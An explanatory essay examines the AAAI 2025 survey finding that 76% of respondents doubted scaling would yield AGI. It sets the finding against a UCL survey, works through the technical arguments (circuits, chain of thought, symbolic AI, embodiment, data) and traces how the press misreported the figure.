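The UCL survey is a useful comparison because O'Donovan and colleagues explain how they found their respondents. They collected 43,325 papers on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language posted on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The papers had 165,226 different authors. The team randomly selected 99,516 of them, sent each an invitation and two reminders, and offered no payment.

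| | AAAI survey | UCL survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | AAAI's members or its wider community | Authors of recent AI papers |
| People invited | Not published | 99,516, chosen at random |
| Dates | Not published; finished by early March 2025 | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| Responses | 475, with fewer on individual themes | 4,260 analysed |
| Response rate | Not published | 7.6% |
| Question about AGI | Will scaling up current approaches yield it? | Is it inevitable? |

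The 7.6% response rate is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the final analysis used 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. This is low, though another recent survey of AI scientists had a similar rate of 8%.

Inviting people at random does not solve self-selection, since over nine in ten of those invited never started the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions are unlikely to be perfectly representative of AI researchers. The advantage of their survey is that readers know which population it targeted and how much of it is missing, neither of which they know for AAAI's survey.

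Both samples lean towards academia to a similar degree. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest worked in industry, government or other public bodies. Geographically, the samples are quite different. Only 25% of UCL's respondents worked in the United States and 29% lived in the European Union, while over half of AAAI's were from North America. O'Donovan and colleagues offered the UCL survey only in English, which may have put off some researchers in non-English-speaking countries.

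Of the UCL respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team did not define AGI.

This does not contradict AAAI's result, since someone who doubts scaling may still expect another method to produce AGI. If 76% of a single group doubted scaling and 51% thought AGI inevitable, at least 27% would hold both views, because the two percentages add up to 127%.

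The UCL result also shows how much a neutral option can change the reported percentage. Leaving out the 25% who chose neither would raise the share who think AGI is inevitable from 51% to 68%.

The UCL survey offers mixed evidence on whether researchers in companies are more optimistic than academics. Those in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but they were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7%, compared with 4% of those in universities and research organisations). O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how the two groups differed on AGI, which would be the most useful comparison for interpreting AAAI's mostly academic sample.

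## Why did the report's authors doubt that scaling would be enough?

AAAI's page of survey results includes no reasons why 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would be enough. The arguments against scaling come from the panel, in the AAAI report and in interviews that panel members Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi gave after its release. Respondents may or may not have shared the panel's reasons.

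### The abilities that models lacked

The AGI chapter has two pages on open research problems. According to The Decoder, these include long-term planning, continual learning, causal reasoning, interaction with the real world and structured "episodic" memory (a record of particular past events). The panel thought these gaps remained despite the recent success of reasoning models.

Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, uses the example of making a sandwich to show why planning is hard. Making a sandwich requires getting bread, which means walking to the kitchen, which means stepping over the cat on the floor but stopping if it suddenly gets up. People plan at several levels, so if the cat moves, they change their next step but still plan to make the sandwich.

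Suppose instead that a system works through a long chain of steps, gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake. It will finish 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps almost never. If scaling raised its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it would finish 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Scaling could therefore let a system manage longer tasks, and a system that corrects its own mistakes would do better than these figures. Poor planning is a serious weakness, but scaling might be able to fix it.

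Continual learning is a different kind of problem. If an office corrects a new human assistant on Monday about how one client likes its invoices, the assistant remembers this on Tuesday, and after a year has absorbed hundreds of similar lessons. An LLM's parameters normally stay fixed once its developers finish training it. The LLM can follow a correction while the text is part of its input, but a new conversation on Tuesday starts from the same parameters as before, and this would also be true of a model ten times larger.

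Developers can work around this by saving corrections in a file that the model reads at the start of each session. This simple form of episodic memory should be enough for the layout of an invoice. But notes may not replace an experienced bookkeeper's judgement about which figures look wrong, since much of that judgement is hard to write down.

Bouchard claims that LLMs have made no progress on a similar list of problems, including continual learning and generalisation. A reader of the essay replied that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had reached human-level performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The reader is surely right that this is some progress on generalisation.

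The exchange also shows that a list of missing abilities is not enough to argue against scaling. Such a list covers only what models do badly at one moment, and LLMs had already acquired abilities, such as translation, that nobody had programmed into them. A critic also has to explain why more computing power and data would not produce the missing ability. This is straightforward to explain for continual learning, and Russell offered a more ambitious explanation for conceptual understanding in general.

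### Russell's argument about circuits

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Live Science that current approaches "all involve training large feedforward circuits", and that circuits are a poor way to represent concepts. A feedforward circuit is a network of simple operations in which signals travel from input to output without looping back.

Essentially all LLMs use the transformer, a design made of stacked layers. Each layer combines information from different tokens and passes the result to the next layer. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) treats the number of layers as a constant, because a model's layer count doesn't change with the length of its input. The model therefore performs the same number of consecutive operations to produce each token, whether the question is easy or hard.

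This matters because some concepts are simple to state as a procedure but very awkward to build as a shallow circuit. One example is whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. To find out, you can start with "even", read one digit at a time and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1. This procedure works for a string of any length.

Now suppose an engineer has to answer the question with only two layers of logic gates. Each gate in the first layer recognises a pattern of digits, and a single gate in the second layer outputs "odd" if any of those patterns is present. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so each pattern has to specify the whole string. For strings of *n* digits, the number of gates in the first layer is:

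$$2^{n-1}$$

The circuit has 512 gates for 10 digits, 524,288 for 20 and about 550 billion for 40. It is in effect a list of every string whose answer is "odd", which Russell called "a glorified lookup table".

According to this argument, no training dataset will contain every string, so a network of this kind learns part of the table, along with rough rules that happen to fit its examples. It does well on inputs that resemble those examples but may fail on others for no obvious reason. Russell described the result as "piecemeal representation with gaps". On this view, a larger network with more data fills in more of the table but never acquires the procedure.

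Real transformers are much more capable than two layers of logic gates and can in principle solve the odd-or-even problem, but they have similar limits. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) summarises earlier proofs that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems without growing too fast as the input gets longer, if their gates can take a majority vote over any number of signals.

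One problem that probably lies outside this class is deciding, from a list of one-way streets, whether you can get from one place to another. This is not certain, because the proof relies on an unproven conjecture that most complexity theorists believe. A person can trace routes street by street for as many steps as the map requires, but a transformer that answers immediately has to finish within its fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal also cite an experiment by Dziri and colleagues in which GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of steps that depend on one another.

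The mathematical limit applies to one fixed model given longer and longer inputs. A deeper model could handle larger maps, and no real task involves an infinite one. The proofs therefore don't show that scaling must fail on the problems people care about. Russell's argument also depends on the claims that the necessary model size and data grow too quickly and that the gaps remaining as models scale are serious.

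### The gap in superhuman Go programs

As evidence of such gaps, Russell said that "ordinary human players" could easily beat supposedly superhuman programs at the board game Go. He was drawing on *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which he co-authored.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by occupying the last empty point next to it. To see whether a group is in danger, a player has to follow its stones and look for empty points around them. This is the same general kind of procedure as tracing a route through streets.

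The team attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to evaluate positions and searches possible sequences of moves. The team trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The team then added a defense against this and trained a second adversary against the defended program.

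The second adversary lured KataGo into building a large group in the shape of a ring, and then captured it. KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often recognised the danger only one move before losing the group. Giving KataGo more time to search helped, but not enough:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the adversary won | Games played |
|---|---|---|
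| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the protected version, and the others are for the original. KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

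Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. Others later used similar attacks against several other leading programs.

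Russell's "ordinary" and "easily" are too strong, because Pelrine was an expert who had learned a specific trick from a program built to find it. People had been playing against KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. But the result shows that a program can be far better than people on average and still get something basic about the game wrong. Marcus reports in *David beats Go-liath* that Russell told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines".

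Russell's argument fits quite well with what happened when KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness. They started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The adversary then failed to win any of 50 games against a later version that searched 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring attack to win 47% of its games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move. If KataGo had learned the general rule about groups, it should not have needed another repair for a variation of the same attack.

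That doesn't show that fixed depth caused the weakness. Wang and colleagues found that the network's internal activity differed between ring positions and nearly identical positions without a ring, mainly from its 26th layer onwards, but they did not work out why it misjudged the rings. They also thought that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, and that much more training against such attacks might make KataGo impractical to exploit. Applying the finding to language models requires a further inference, because they are trained in a different way on a far wider range of material.

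### What writing out steps changes

The main reply to Russell is that a reasoning model can make many passes through its layers before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. To decide whether a string has an odd number of ones, it can write "odd" or "even" after each digit and carry the result forward. A string of 40 digits then takes 40 easy steps and doesn't require a table with 550 billion entries. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought.

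Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much it adds. If *n* is the length of the input and *t(n)* is the number of intermediate tokens, their main result on running time is:

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

Here TIME(*t(n)*) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *t(n)* steps. CoT(*t(n)*) is the set that transformers can solve by writing about *t(n)* intermediate tokens. The wavy line means that the formula leaves out some slowly growing factors. The left half means that a transformer needs roughly one token for each step of the Turing machine. The proof constructs such a transformer, which looks back at earlier tokens and uses them as memory. The right half gives an upper limit on what the extra tokens can achieve.

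The benefit depends heavily on how many tokens the model writes:

| Number of intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to the logarithm of *n* | At most slightly more, and probably still not the street problem |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading the input once |
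| Proportional to *n*² | The street problem |
| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n* |

Other theorists have reached similar conclusions under different assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a proof by Li and colleagues that a chain of thought lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers. In their survey of the field, Kolaitis and Sengupta treat it as established that a chain of thought makes transformers strictly more powerful. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) starts from Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds and examines more closely how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps.

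These proofs refute the simplest version of Russell's argument, in which fixed depth puts some concepts permanently out of reach. They are less helpful against his point about gaps, because a proof that some setting of the parameters would solve a problem does not show that training will find it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) addresses part of this difficulty by proving that transformers can learn step-by-step reasoning and extend it to longer problems. But such results are easiest to prove for mathematical tasks with exact rules, which most everyday concepts lack.

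The amount of computation required is another limitation. If the street problem takes *n*² steps, a map described in 1,000 tokens could require around a million tokens of working. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Their constructions also use an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design.

KataGo gives some reason for caution too. Its search also uses extra computing power on each decision, which made it harder to beat, but it judged the positions it explored with the same flawed network. A reasoning model could likewise repeat the same misunderstanding at every step. It has an advantage over KataGo because it can in principle write out a rule and apply it stone by stone. Only testing can show whether it does so reliably, since neither Russell's argument nor the proofs can settle that.

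### The case for symbolic AI

Many critics of scaling would rather give a system the procedure directly. In symbolic AI, a programmer can write the rule for multiplication once, and the computer will apply it correctly to numbers of any length that fit in its memory. Live Science's article on the survey mentions a related idea, probabilistic programming, in which researchers express uncertain knowledge as a program. The experts described in the article thought this might come closer to AGI than current circuits.

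Rossi's main complaint about neural networks was inconsistency. She told IBM that some models could solve Olympiad mathematics problems at gold-medal level, yet still failed at arithmetic a schoolchild can do. She suggested having a language model propose an answer and a symbolic component check whether it makes logical sense. IBM was developing this combination in a project inspired by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Rossi works at IBM, so she had a professional interest in the approach, but that doesn't affect whether her complaint about arithmetic is correct.

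Symbolic methods can also reduce the amount of training data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who did her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a system that answers questions about scenes, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A neural network identifies the objects, and a symbolic algorithm works out how they are related. Mao told *Nature*, in the article republished by Scientific American, that a neural network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her system needed a tenth as many, and it reached 92% with 7,000. The reduction may be much smaller on other tasks, because words such as "behind" have an unusually clear logic.

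In the chapter on reasoning, the panel notes that symbolic solvers already check the designs of computer hardware and software, where a plausible answer is not good enough. The panel leaves open how far symbolic reasoning will be "necessary or sufficient" to overcome the limitations of LLMs, and whether AGI-level reasoning will require breakthroughs beyond both LLMs and symbolic methods.

Respondents on the reasoning theme were more definite. Of these, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques, including 24.8% who put the minimum at 75% or more. The 61.8% amounts to about 160 people, a third of everyone who took the survey. Since 79% of those who chose the theme called it relevant to their own research, they may well include a larger share of specialists in symbolic methods than the field as a whole.

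The history of symbolic AI also gives reasons for doubt. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense as logical statements, such as "people love their children". It now contains more than 25 million statements. But not everyone loves their children, and everyday knowledge is full of such exceptions. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT who uses symbolic methods herself, told *Nature* that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

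Joining the two kinds of system is also hard. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus reported asking GPT-3 to translate a question into Cyc's logical language. The question was whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. GPT-3's translation looked convincing at first, but it implied that the date was touching the object. Even if a symbolic system makes no reasoning errors, a mistranslation like that can lead it to a useless conclusion.

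The best reply to the case for symbolic AI is that language models can use symbolic tools, as Program-Aided Language does with Python, without being rebuilt around logic. A larger model may also write better programs. On this view, exact rules matter, but researchers don't need to build them into the model by hand.

### Learning through a body

Alan Mackworth of the University of British Columbia, who chaired the chapter on embodied AI, argues that an agent can get common sense only by interacting with the world. Text often leaves out things that everyone already knows, such as how a full cup behaves when someone tilts it. Mackworth thinks video is not enough either, because watching it does not teach an agent how to act.

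His argument is partly about cause and effect. A system that has watched thousands of hours of weather and barometers will learn that storms tend to follow a falling needle, but observation alone may not tell it whether the needle causes the storm. An agent with a hand could push the needle down and see that the sky stays clear. By repeating such experiments, it could test and correct its ideas about causes, whereas a passive system typically learns only which things occur together.

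In the same chapter, Mackworth qualifies the claim by calling embodiment a sufficient basis for learning about causes, "but not strictly necessary". He also sees no intrinsic obstacle so far to building embodied agents with human-level abilities, and thinks researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. He is therefore arguing for a change in how AI learns, not predicting that AGI is remote.

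Respondents were similarly moderate about embodiment. Three-quarters called it important for future research, but they could still think AGI possible without it. When asked whether research on embodied AI requires robots or can use simulated worlds, 52% called robots useful and only 20%, about 30 people, called them essential.

A critic could reply that acting on the world does not require a physical body. A software agent that changes a line of code, runs the program and sees a test fail has performed an experiment. Text also contains the results of many experiments by other people. This reply is strong for programming and mathematics, where the agent can easily try almost anything, but weaker for nursing or plumbing, where a simulation may omit exactly the details that make the job difficult. How much this weakness matters depends on the definition of AGI, because a definition limited to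 cognitive tasks may not include physical jobs.

### Running out of text

The last argument is that developers may be unable to keep scaling. Live Science reported projections that they would probably run out of human-written data by the end of the 2020s. A model with 10 trillion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens of text at the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter used earlier. The shortage would be worse if Russell is right that networks learn concepts piecemeal, because they would need a great many examples of each concept.

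People seem to need far less training data than AI systems. Bouchard cites AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. It began by imitating 971,000 games between humans, which would take about 18.5 years to play at ten minutes each. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years to reach the level of the best human players.

Developers could train models on text that other models have written, but over several generations of this "synthetic" data, rare facts disappear and errors build up, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a certain rare bird, and a model has learned that frequency perfectly. If it writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them will mention the bird. The successor then couldn't learn about the bird from that text or pass the information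 on to later models. A larger sample would make this loss less likely, but even rarer facts could still disappear.

The best reply is that developers can check synthetic data before training on it. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, which solves Olympiad geometry problems, on synthetic problems written in a symbolic language that makes the solutions easier to check. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code also produces new training material that a program can score. In such cases developers can discard the mistakes, so the supply of human text no longer limits how much training data they have. Synthetic data helps much less in fields where answers are hard to check.

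Even unlimited and perfectly scored training data can leave gaps in what a system learns. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, so it could generate as many games as its developers' computing budget allowed, and the rules determined who won each one. It still became superhuman without learning to protect a ring of stones, presumably because that mistake so rarely lost it a game in self-play.

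## How did the press and later writers report the result?

New Scientist reported the survey on 14 March 2025, and AFP, Futurism, Gizmodo and Live Science had covered it by the end of the month. They gave the correct figure but attached it to the wrong claim. Some versions of the claim were about language models, and others were about whether it was wise to spend billions on data centres.

### How the story spread

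New Scientist interviewed Russell and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University who was not on the AAAI panel. Russell said the "vast investments in scaling" had always seemed misplaced to him, because nobody had made a comparable effort to understand what was going on. He thought the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had levelled off about a year earlier. Narayanan doubted giving models more time on each answer would be a "silver bullet".

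Other outlets reused these remarks. Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, published on the news site Futurism, quoted both researchers, and the discussion site Slashdot relayed that article on 22 March. TechSpot also quoted both, and TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* quoted Russell. Someone who read all four might have thought that several independent sources had reached the same verdict, when much of it came from one set of interviews.

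Some coverage omitted Russell's qualification "in the conventional sense". TechSpot made the much broader claim that the performance of cutting-edge models "has plateaued", but later in the same article reported that OpenAI had improved performance by letting models spend longer on each answer. Both TechSpot and Landymore presented this method, known as inference-time scaling, as an alternative to scaling. AAAI's published wording leaves open whether it counts as scaling, so these articles gave readers a narrower idea of the term than some respondents may have had.

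AFP's article followed on 28 March. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) contrasted the survey with predictions by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Gizmodo's article appeared on 30 March. In mid-April, ELLIS Alicante posted an extract from a press article that quoted its scientific director.

The New York Times cited the survey in a May article that questioned whether anyone could be sure that AGI was "just around the corner". Slashdot excerpted the article. Just before the survey result, the article quoted Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, who shared the respondents' doubts. He said that the technology his industry was building was "not sufficient to get there".

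### What happened to the wording

The table compares AAAI's wording with six retellings.

| Source | What most respondents said, in this version | Change from AAAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | "Scaling up current AI approaches" is unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI | – |
| Barfield | "Scaling up current approaches" is unlikely to produce AGI | None that matters |
| TechSpot | Adding computing power and data to current models is unlikely to lead to AGI | Explains "scaling" |
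| Live Science | Scaling up LLMs is unlikely to achieve AGI | Replaces all current approaches with LLMs |
| Gizmodo | Scaling up current approaches "will not be sufficient" for AGI | Replaces a judgement of likelihood with a flat denial |
| The New York Times | The methods behind today's technology are unlikely to lead to AGI | Leaves out scaling |
| ELLIS Alicante, subheading | AI needs a different approach to surpass its current capabilities | Leaves out scaling and AGI |

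Barfield's and TechSpot's changes are harmless, as are some small factual discrepancies. Gizmodo counted 24 researchers behind the report and Slashdot counted 25; the total depends on whether Rossi is included. The New York Times called AAAI a 40-year-old society, though it was founded in 1979.

Live Science misreported the question as being about LLMs alone, when it covered all current AI approaches. Its version is probably still true, since anyone who doubts that all current approaches together will produce AGI should also doubt that LLMs alone will. The bigger problem is that readers may assume the respondents had confidence in some other existing method.

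The New York Times's version could overstate the respondents' doubt. A researcher might think that an LLM will become AGI once someone gives it a lasting memory, but that more computing power will never produce that memory. She would tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to work, but she would not agree that today's methods are unlikely to lead to AGI, because she thinks they provide nearly everything it needs. AAAI's figures don't show how many respondents held this kind of view, so it is unknown whether three-quarters would have agreed with the newspaper's sentence.

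"Dead end", which both Live Science and Landymore used in their headlines, has the same problem in a stronger form. It implies that the method has to be abandoned, but a method can be insufficient and still get most of the way there. In the 2022 survey of language researchers, at least 40% must have thought that large models were a significant step towards AGI but that scaling would not be enough. Live Science's own article also makes its headline look too strong, because it reported that progress was not dead and that respondents saw an "exciting path forward" in combining reasoning models with other machine learning systems.

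Live Science also wrote in its headline that "scientists agree", which leaves out the 24% who did not express doubt. Its opening sentence called the respondents "industry experts", although most were academics. This error matters because readers would reasonably find it more striking for people inside the industry to reject its main strategy than for a group of mostly university researchers to do so.

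According to Landymore's headline, the researchers also said that the industry was "pouring billions" into the dead end, but none of AAAI's four published results on AGI concerns spending. The references to billions came from Russell's interview and Landymore's own reporting, which included $56 billion of venture capital for generative AI in 2024 and Microsoft's commitment to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

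That money may have been well spent even if scaling doesn't produce AGI, since data centres also run products that people already use. Thomas Dietterich, a member of the AAAI panel, told Live Science that companies were betting on "high-value applications" of generative AI. He expected many start-ups to fail and some to be "wildly successful", and noted that big technological advances had taken 10 to 20 years to show big returns. Russell, another panel member, was much harsher, saying in the same article that the companies had invested too much to admit a mistake, so "all they can do is double down".

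The subheading in ELLIS Alicante's extract differs most from the survey because it refers to surpassing current capabilities, which is a far lower bar than AGI. A respondent could easily expect larger models to keep improving for years without becoming generally intelligent. The article's text is much more accurate, giving the question as whether an increase in current approaches will achieve AGI.

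This gap between heading and text was common. The Decoder referred to language models in its headline but "existing AI systems" in its article, and TechFinitive had a similar mismatch. Live Science summed up the survey as a dead end, while RTInsights used the headline "Cautious Optimism for AGI". That headline has some basis in what respondents wanted researchers to do, but most respondents were not optimistic about scaling.

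TechSpot and IBM both wrote of "growing skepticism". A single survey can't show that skepticism grew, and the 2022 survey asked too different a question for a comparison to show a trend.

### Whose opinions were they?

Gizmodo opened its article by saying that "a panel of hundreds" of AI researchers thought the field was pursuing AGI the wrong way. The panel had 25 members, and the hundreds were survey respondents. Gizmodo separated the two groups later in the article, but the opening gives the result an authority it lacks, because panel members spent months discussing the report, while respondents filled in a questionnaire and nothing suggests that they discussed their answers.

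Live Science made the opposite mistake by presenting a panel member's opinion as the respondents'. It reported that current models probably had "fundamental limitations in their architecture" and attributed this to "the survey experts". The only evidence it gave was Russell's argument about circuits. AAAI did not publish respondents' reasons, and someone could have answered "very unlikely" because of a shortage of data or an exceptionally demanding definition of AGI, without having considered circuits. Landymore and TechSpot handled this better by quoting Russell as someone who had worked on the report.

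IBM's article has a milder version of the problem. It reported that most surveyed researchers thought deep learning alone was not enough, then added that "they argue" AI must integrate structured reasoning and a deeper understanding of cause and effect. The survey answers on symbolic techniques partly support the claim about structured reasoning. But the sentence as a whole is closer to the views of Rossi, whom IBM interviewed for the article, and it matches IBM's own research programme.

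Another error was Live Science's statement that 79% of "the survey's respondents" disagreed that the perception of AI's capabilities matches reality. Only 36% of respondents answered the questions on that theme, so the 79% represents about 135 people, or 28% of the sample. Those who did not answer may have held the same view.

Live Science also attributed the 79% to stalled benchmark scores, the absence of GPT-5 and the success of DeepSeek, writing that respondents saw a mismatch "for these reasons". The survey question did not cover reasons. Anyone who answered in 2024 could not have been thinking of DeepSeek's reasoning model, which came out in January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 later in 2025.

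Gizmodo misread a neighbouring figure. It reported that 90% thought the mismatch was hindering research and that "74% of that number" blamed hype for driving the field's direction, which would be about 67% of those who answered. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the 74% is a share of everyone who answered the question, and is the largest of three answers that together make up the 90%.

The website Best of AI then merged two survey questions in what looks like an automated summary of the Gizmodo article. It reported that 79% of respondents thought the discrepancy was hindering research, but 79% was the share who said there was a discrepancy. The figure for hindering research was 90%. Neither error changes the general picture, but together they show how quickly survey results can become distorted when each writer relies on the previous writer's article.

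To its credit, Gizmodo included a view that complicates its own story. Henry Kautz, who chaired the report's chapter on factuality, told the site that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems, and that perceptions lag "about a year or two behind the technology". Rodney Brooks, who chaired the chapter on perception, told Gizmodo that much public discussion was too accepting of the hype. People who share Kautz's view and people who share Brooks's could both disagree that perception matches reality, for opposite reasons, and the 79% who disagreed would include both groups.

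### The missing warning about self-selection

Live Science, Gizmodo, TechSpot, Landymore, Barfield, The Decoder and IBM did not mention that respondents chose which themes to answer, or warn about self-selection. The omission is hard to excuse for the 79% figure, because the page with that figure begins with the share who answered and ends with a warning that the bias "must be kept in mind".

AAAI described the 76% only as a majority "of respondents" and didn't say how many people had answered the question, so it was natural for journalists to assume that all 475 had. Gizmodo wrote "76% of 475 respondents", which would be 361 people. If only as many people answered the AGI theme as the one on perception, about 130 people gave that answer.

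The Decoder gave the best short account of the sample. It said that 24 researchers had worked on the report and that a "complementary survey" had drawn 475 participants, mainly from academia (67%) and North America (53%), so readers could see that the respondents were not a cross-section of the people building AI. But it overstated the agreement on symbolic AI, describing a "strong consensus" because over 60% of researchers wanted systems to be at least half symbolic. Only respondents who chose the reasoning theme had answered that question, and over a third of them put the minimum at 25% or less.

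The same result reappeared in *Nature* that November, in the article that Scientific American reprinted. According to the article, most AAAI members who were asked said that a "heavy dose" of symbolic AI would be needed to reach human-level intelligence. The published question was about human-level *reasoning*, which is only part of intelligence, and about a third of the sample gave this answer. The article omitted the 76% figure, although it was about whether neural networks could reach AGI.

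AFP did more than most outlets to include other views. Barfield quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at the University of Cambridge, on why academics and company leaders disagree. He suggested that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies investing in them. He also argued that AGI is worth planning for even if it arrives much later than the companies predict.

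Barfield also named the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as exceptions to academic scepticism, because both had warned about the dangers of powerful AI. The contrast is slightly odd, since a person can fear AGI and still think that scaling won't produce it, and Bengio had contributed to the AAAI report's chapter on AGI.

AFP overstated the result most when it wrote that LeCun's view "appears backed by a majority of academics in the field", although "appears" signals some uncertainty. LeCun was talking about LLMs, while the survey question was about current AI in general, and the respondents were not a random sample of academics.

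### From newspapers to policy

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, used the figure in a political argument in *AI's False Gods* (June 2025). The institute argues that the promise of imminent AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". It says companies use this promise to attract investment, and governments use it as an excuse not to deal with the harm that AI already does. It adds that talk of AGI gives AI engineers authority over fields such as medicine and teaching, where nurses and parents know more about what is needed.

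AI Now cited the 84% in the AAAI survey who considered neural networks insufficient as evidence that many researchers disagree with the spreading public belief that AGI is the next big step for LLMs. A page later, it contrasted the companies' claim that AGI could be "as little as two years" away with the 76% who doubted that scaling would produce AGI.

AI Now reported the 76% accurately, and the 84% is quite good evidence for the point it supports. The comparison with a two-year forecast is weaker, because AAAI's question had no date. A researcher who thinks scaling will fail but expects a new technique to produce AGI by 2027 would count towards the 76%. One who expects scaling to work, but only after 30 years of building data centres, would not, even though only this researcher rejects the companies' timetable.

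AFP and The New York Times had already invited the same confusion by placing the result in articles about how soon AGI would come. Doubts about scaling are easy to confuse with doubts about timing because the companies making the boldest predictions in 2025 were also scaling their models. Such doubts do weaken forecasts that depend on scaling, but they don't show how long the alternatives would take. Writers in online debates about short timelines also used the 76% as evidence about timing.

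AI Now also attributed the 84% to a survey of AAAI's members and the 76% to a survey of "nearly five hundred AI researchers", without making clear that both figures came from the same survey. A reader could easily mistake them for separate pieces of evidence.

AI Now's use of the survey is also in some tension with its complaint, in the same chapter, of a "widespread and endemic lack of clarity" about what AGI means and when it might come. If the term is that unclear, answers to a survey question that didn't define AGI are weak evidence too. AI Now could reply that it was testing the companies' claims in the companies' own terms, which seems fair. Its broader complaint, that talk of AGI distracts governments from present harms, doesn't depend on the survey.

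The chapter also draws a parallel with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s to advance AI for military and commercial purposes. AI Now says the programme relied on scaling up computing power and data, and failed even by its own standards. The comparison is a reasonable warning about public spending on ambitious promises, but it is weak evidence about scaling because computers of the 1980s were too slow to test what happens at the scale of modern models.

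METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, cited the AAAI report in *AGI*, a briefing on definitions and potential impacts. The briefing cited it only to show that some people think a few more years of scaling will achieve AGI, while others think "fundamentally new approaches" are needed. It gave no percentage and did not conclude who was right. It defined AGI as AI able to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months.

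Even METR's description of the doubters is a little too strong, since someone can reject scaling as a route to AGI and still think a new combination of old methods will produce it. But the report easily supports the claim that researchers disagree, regardless of the response rate or how many people answered the question.

Others were interested in the AAAI report mainly as a guide to research. Jensen and colleagues described their July 2025 report as a complement to it. They wrote theirs for the Computing Community Consortium, which brings American computer scientists together to plan research, after discussions with researchers at AAAI's conference in February and March and more throughout March. They highlighted AAAI's aim of defining the challenges that remain in making AI "more capable and reliable". The panel's lists of open problems are more useful for that purpose than the 76% figure.

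## What do researchers who expect AGI soon object?

The 76% figure also came up on two online forums where people argue about how soon AGI will come. On LessWrong, whose members often discuss the dangers of advanced AI, someone posted it with a few of the survey's other results. A longer argument appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members work on making advanced AI safe. Bouchard's post there, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, cited the figure as evidence that the movement was overestimating how close AGI was.

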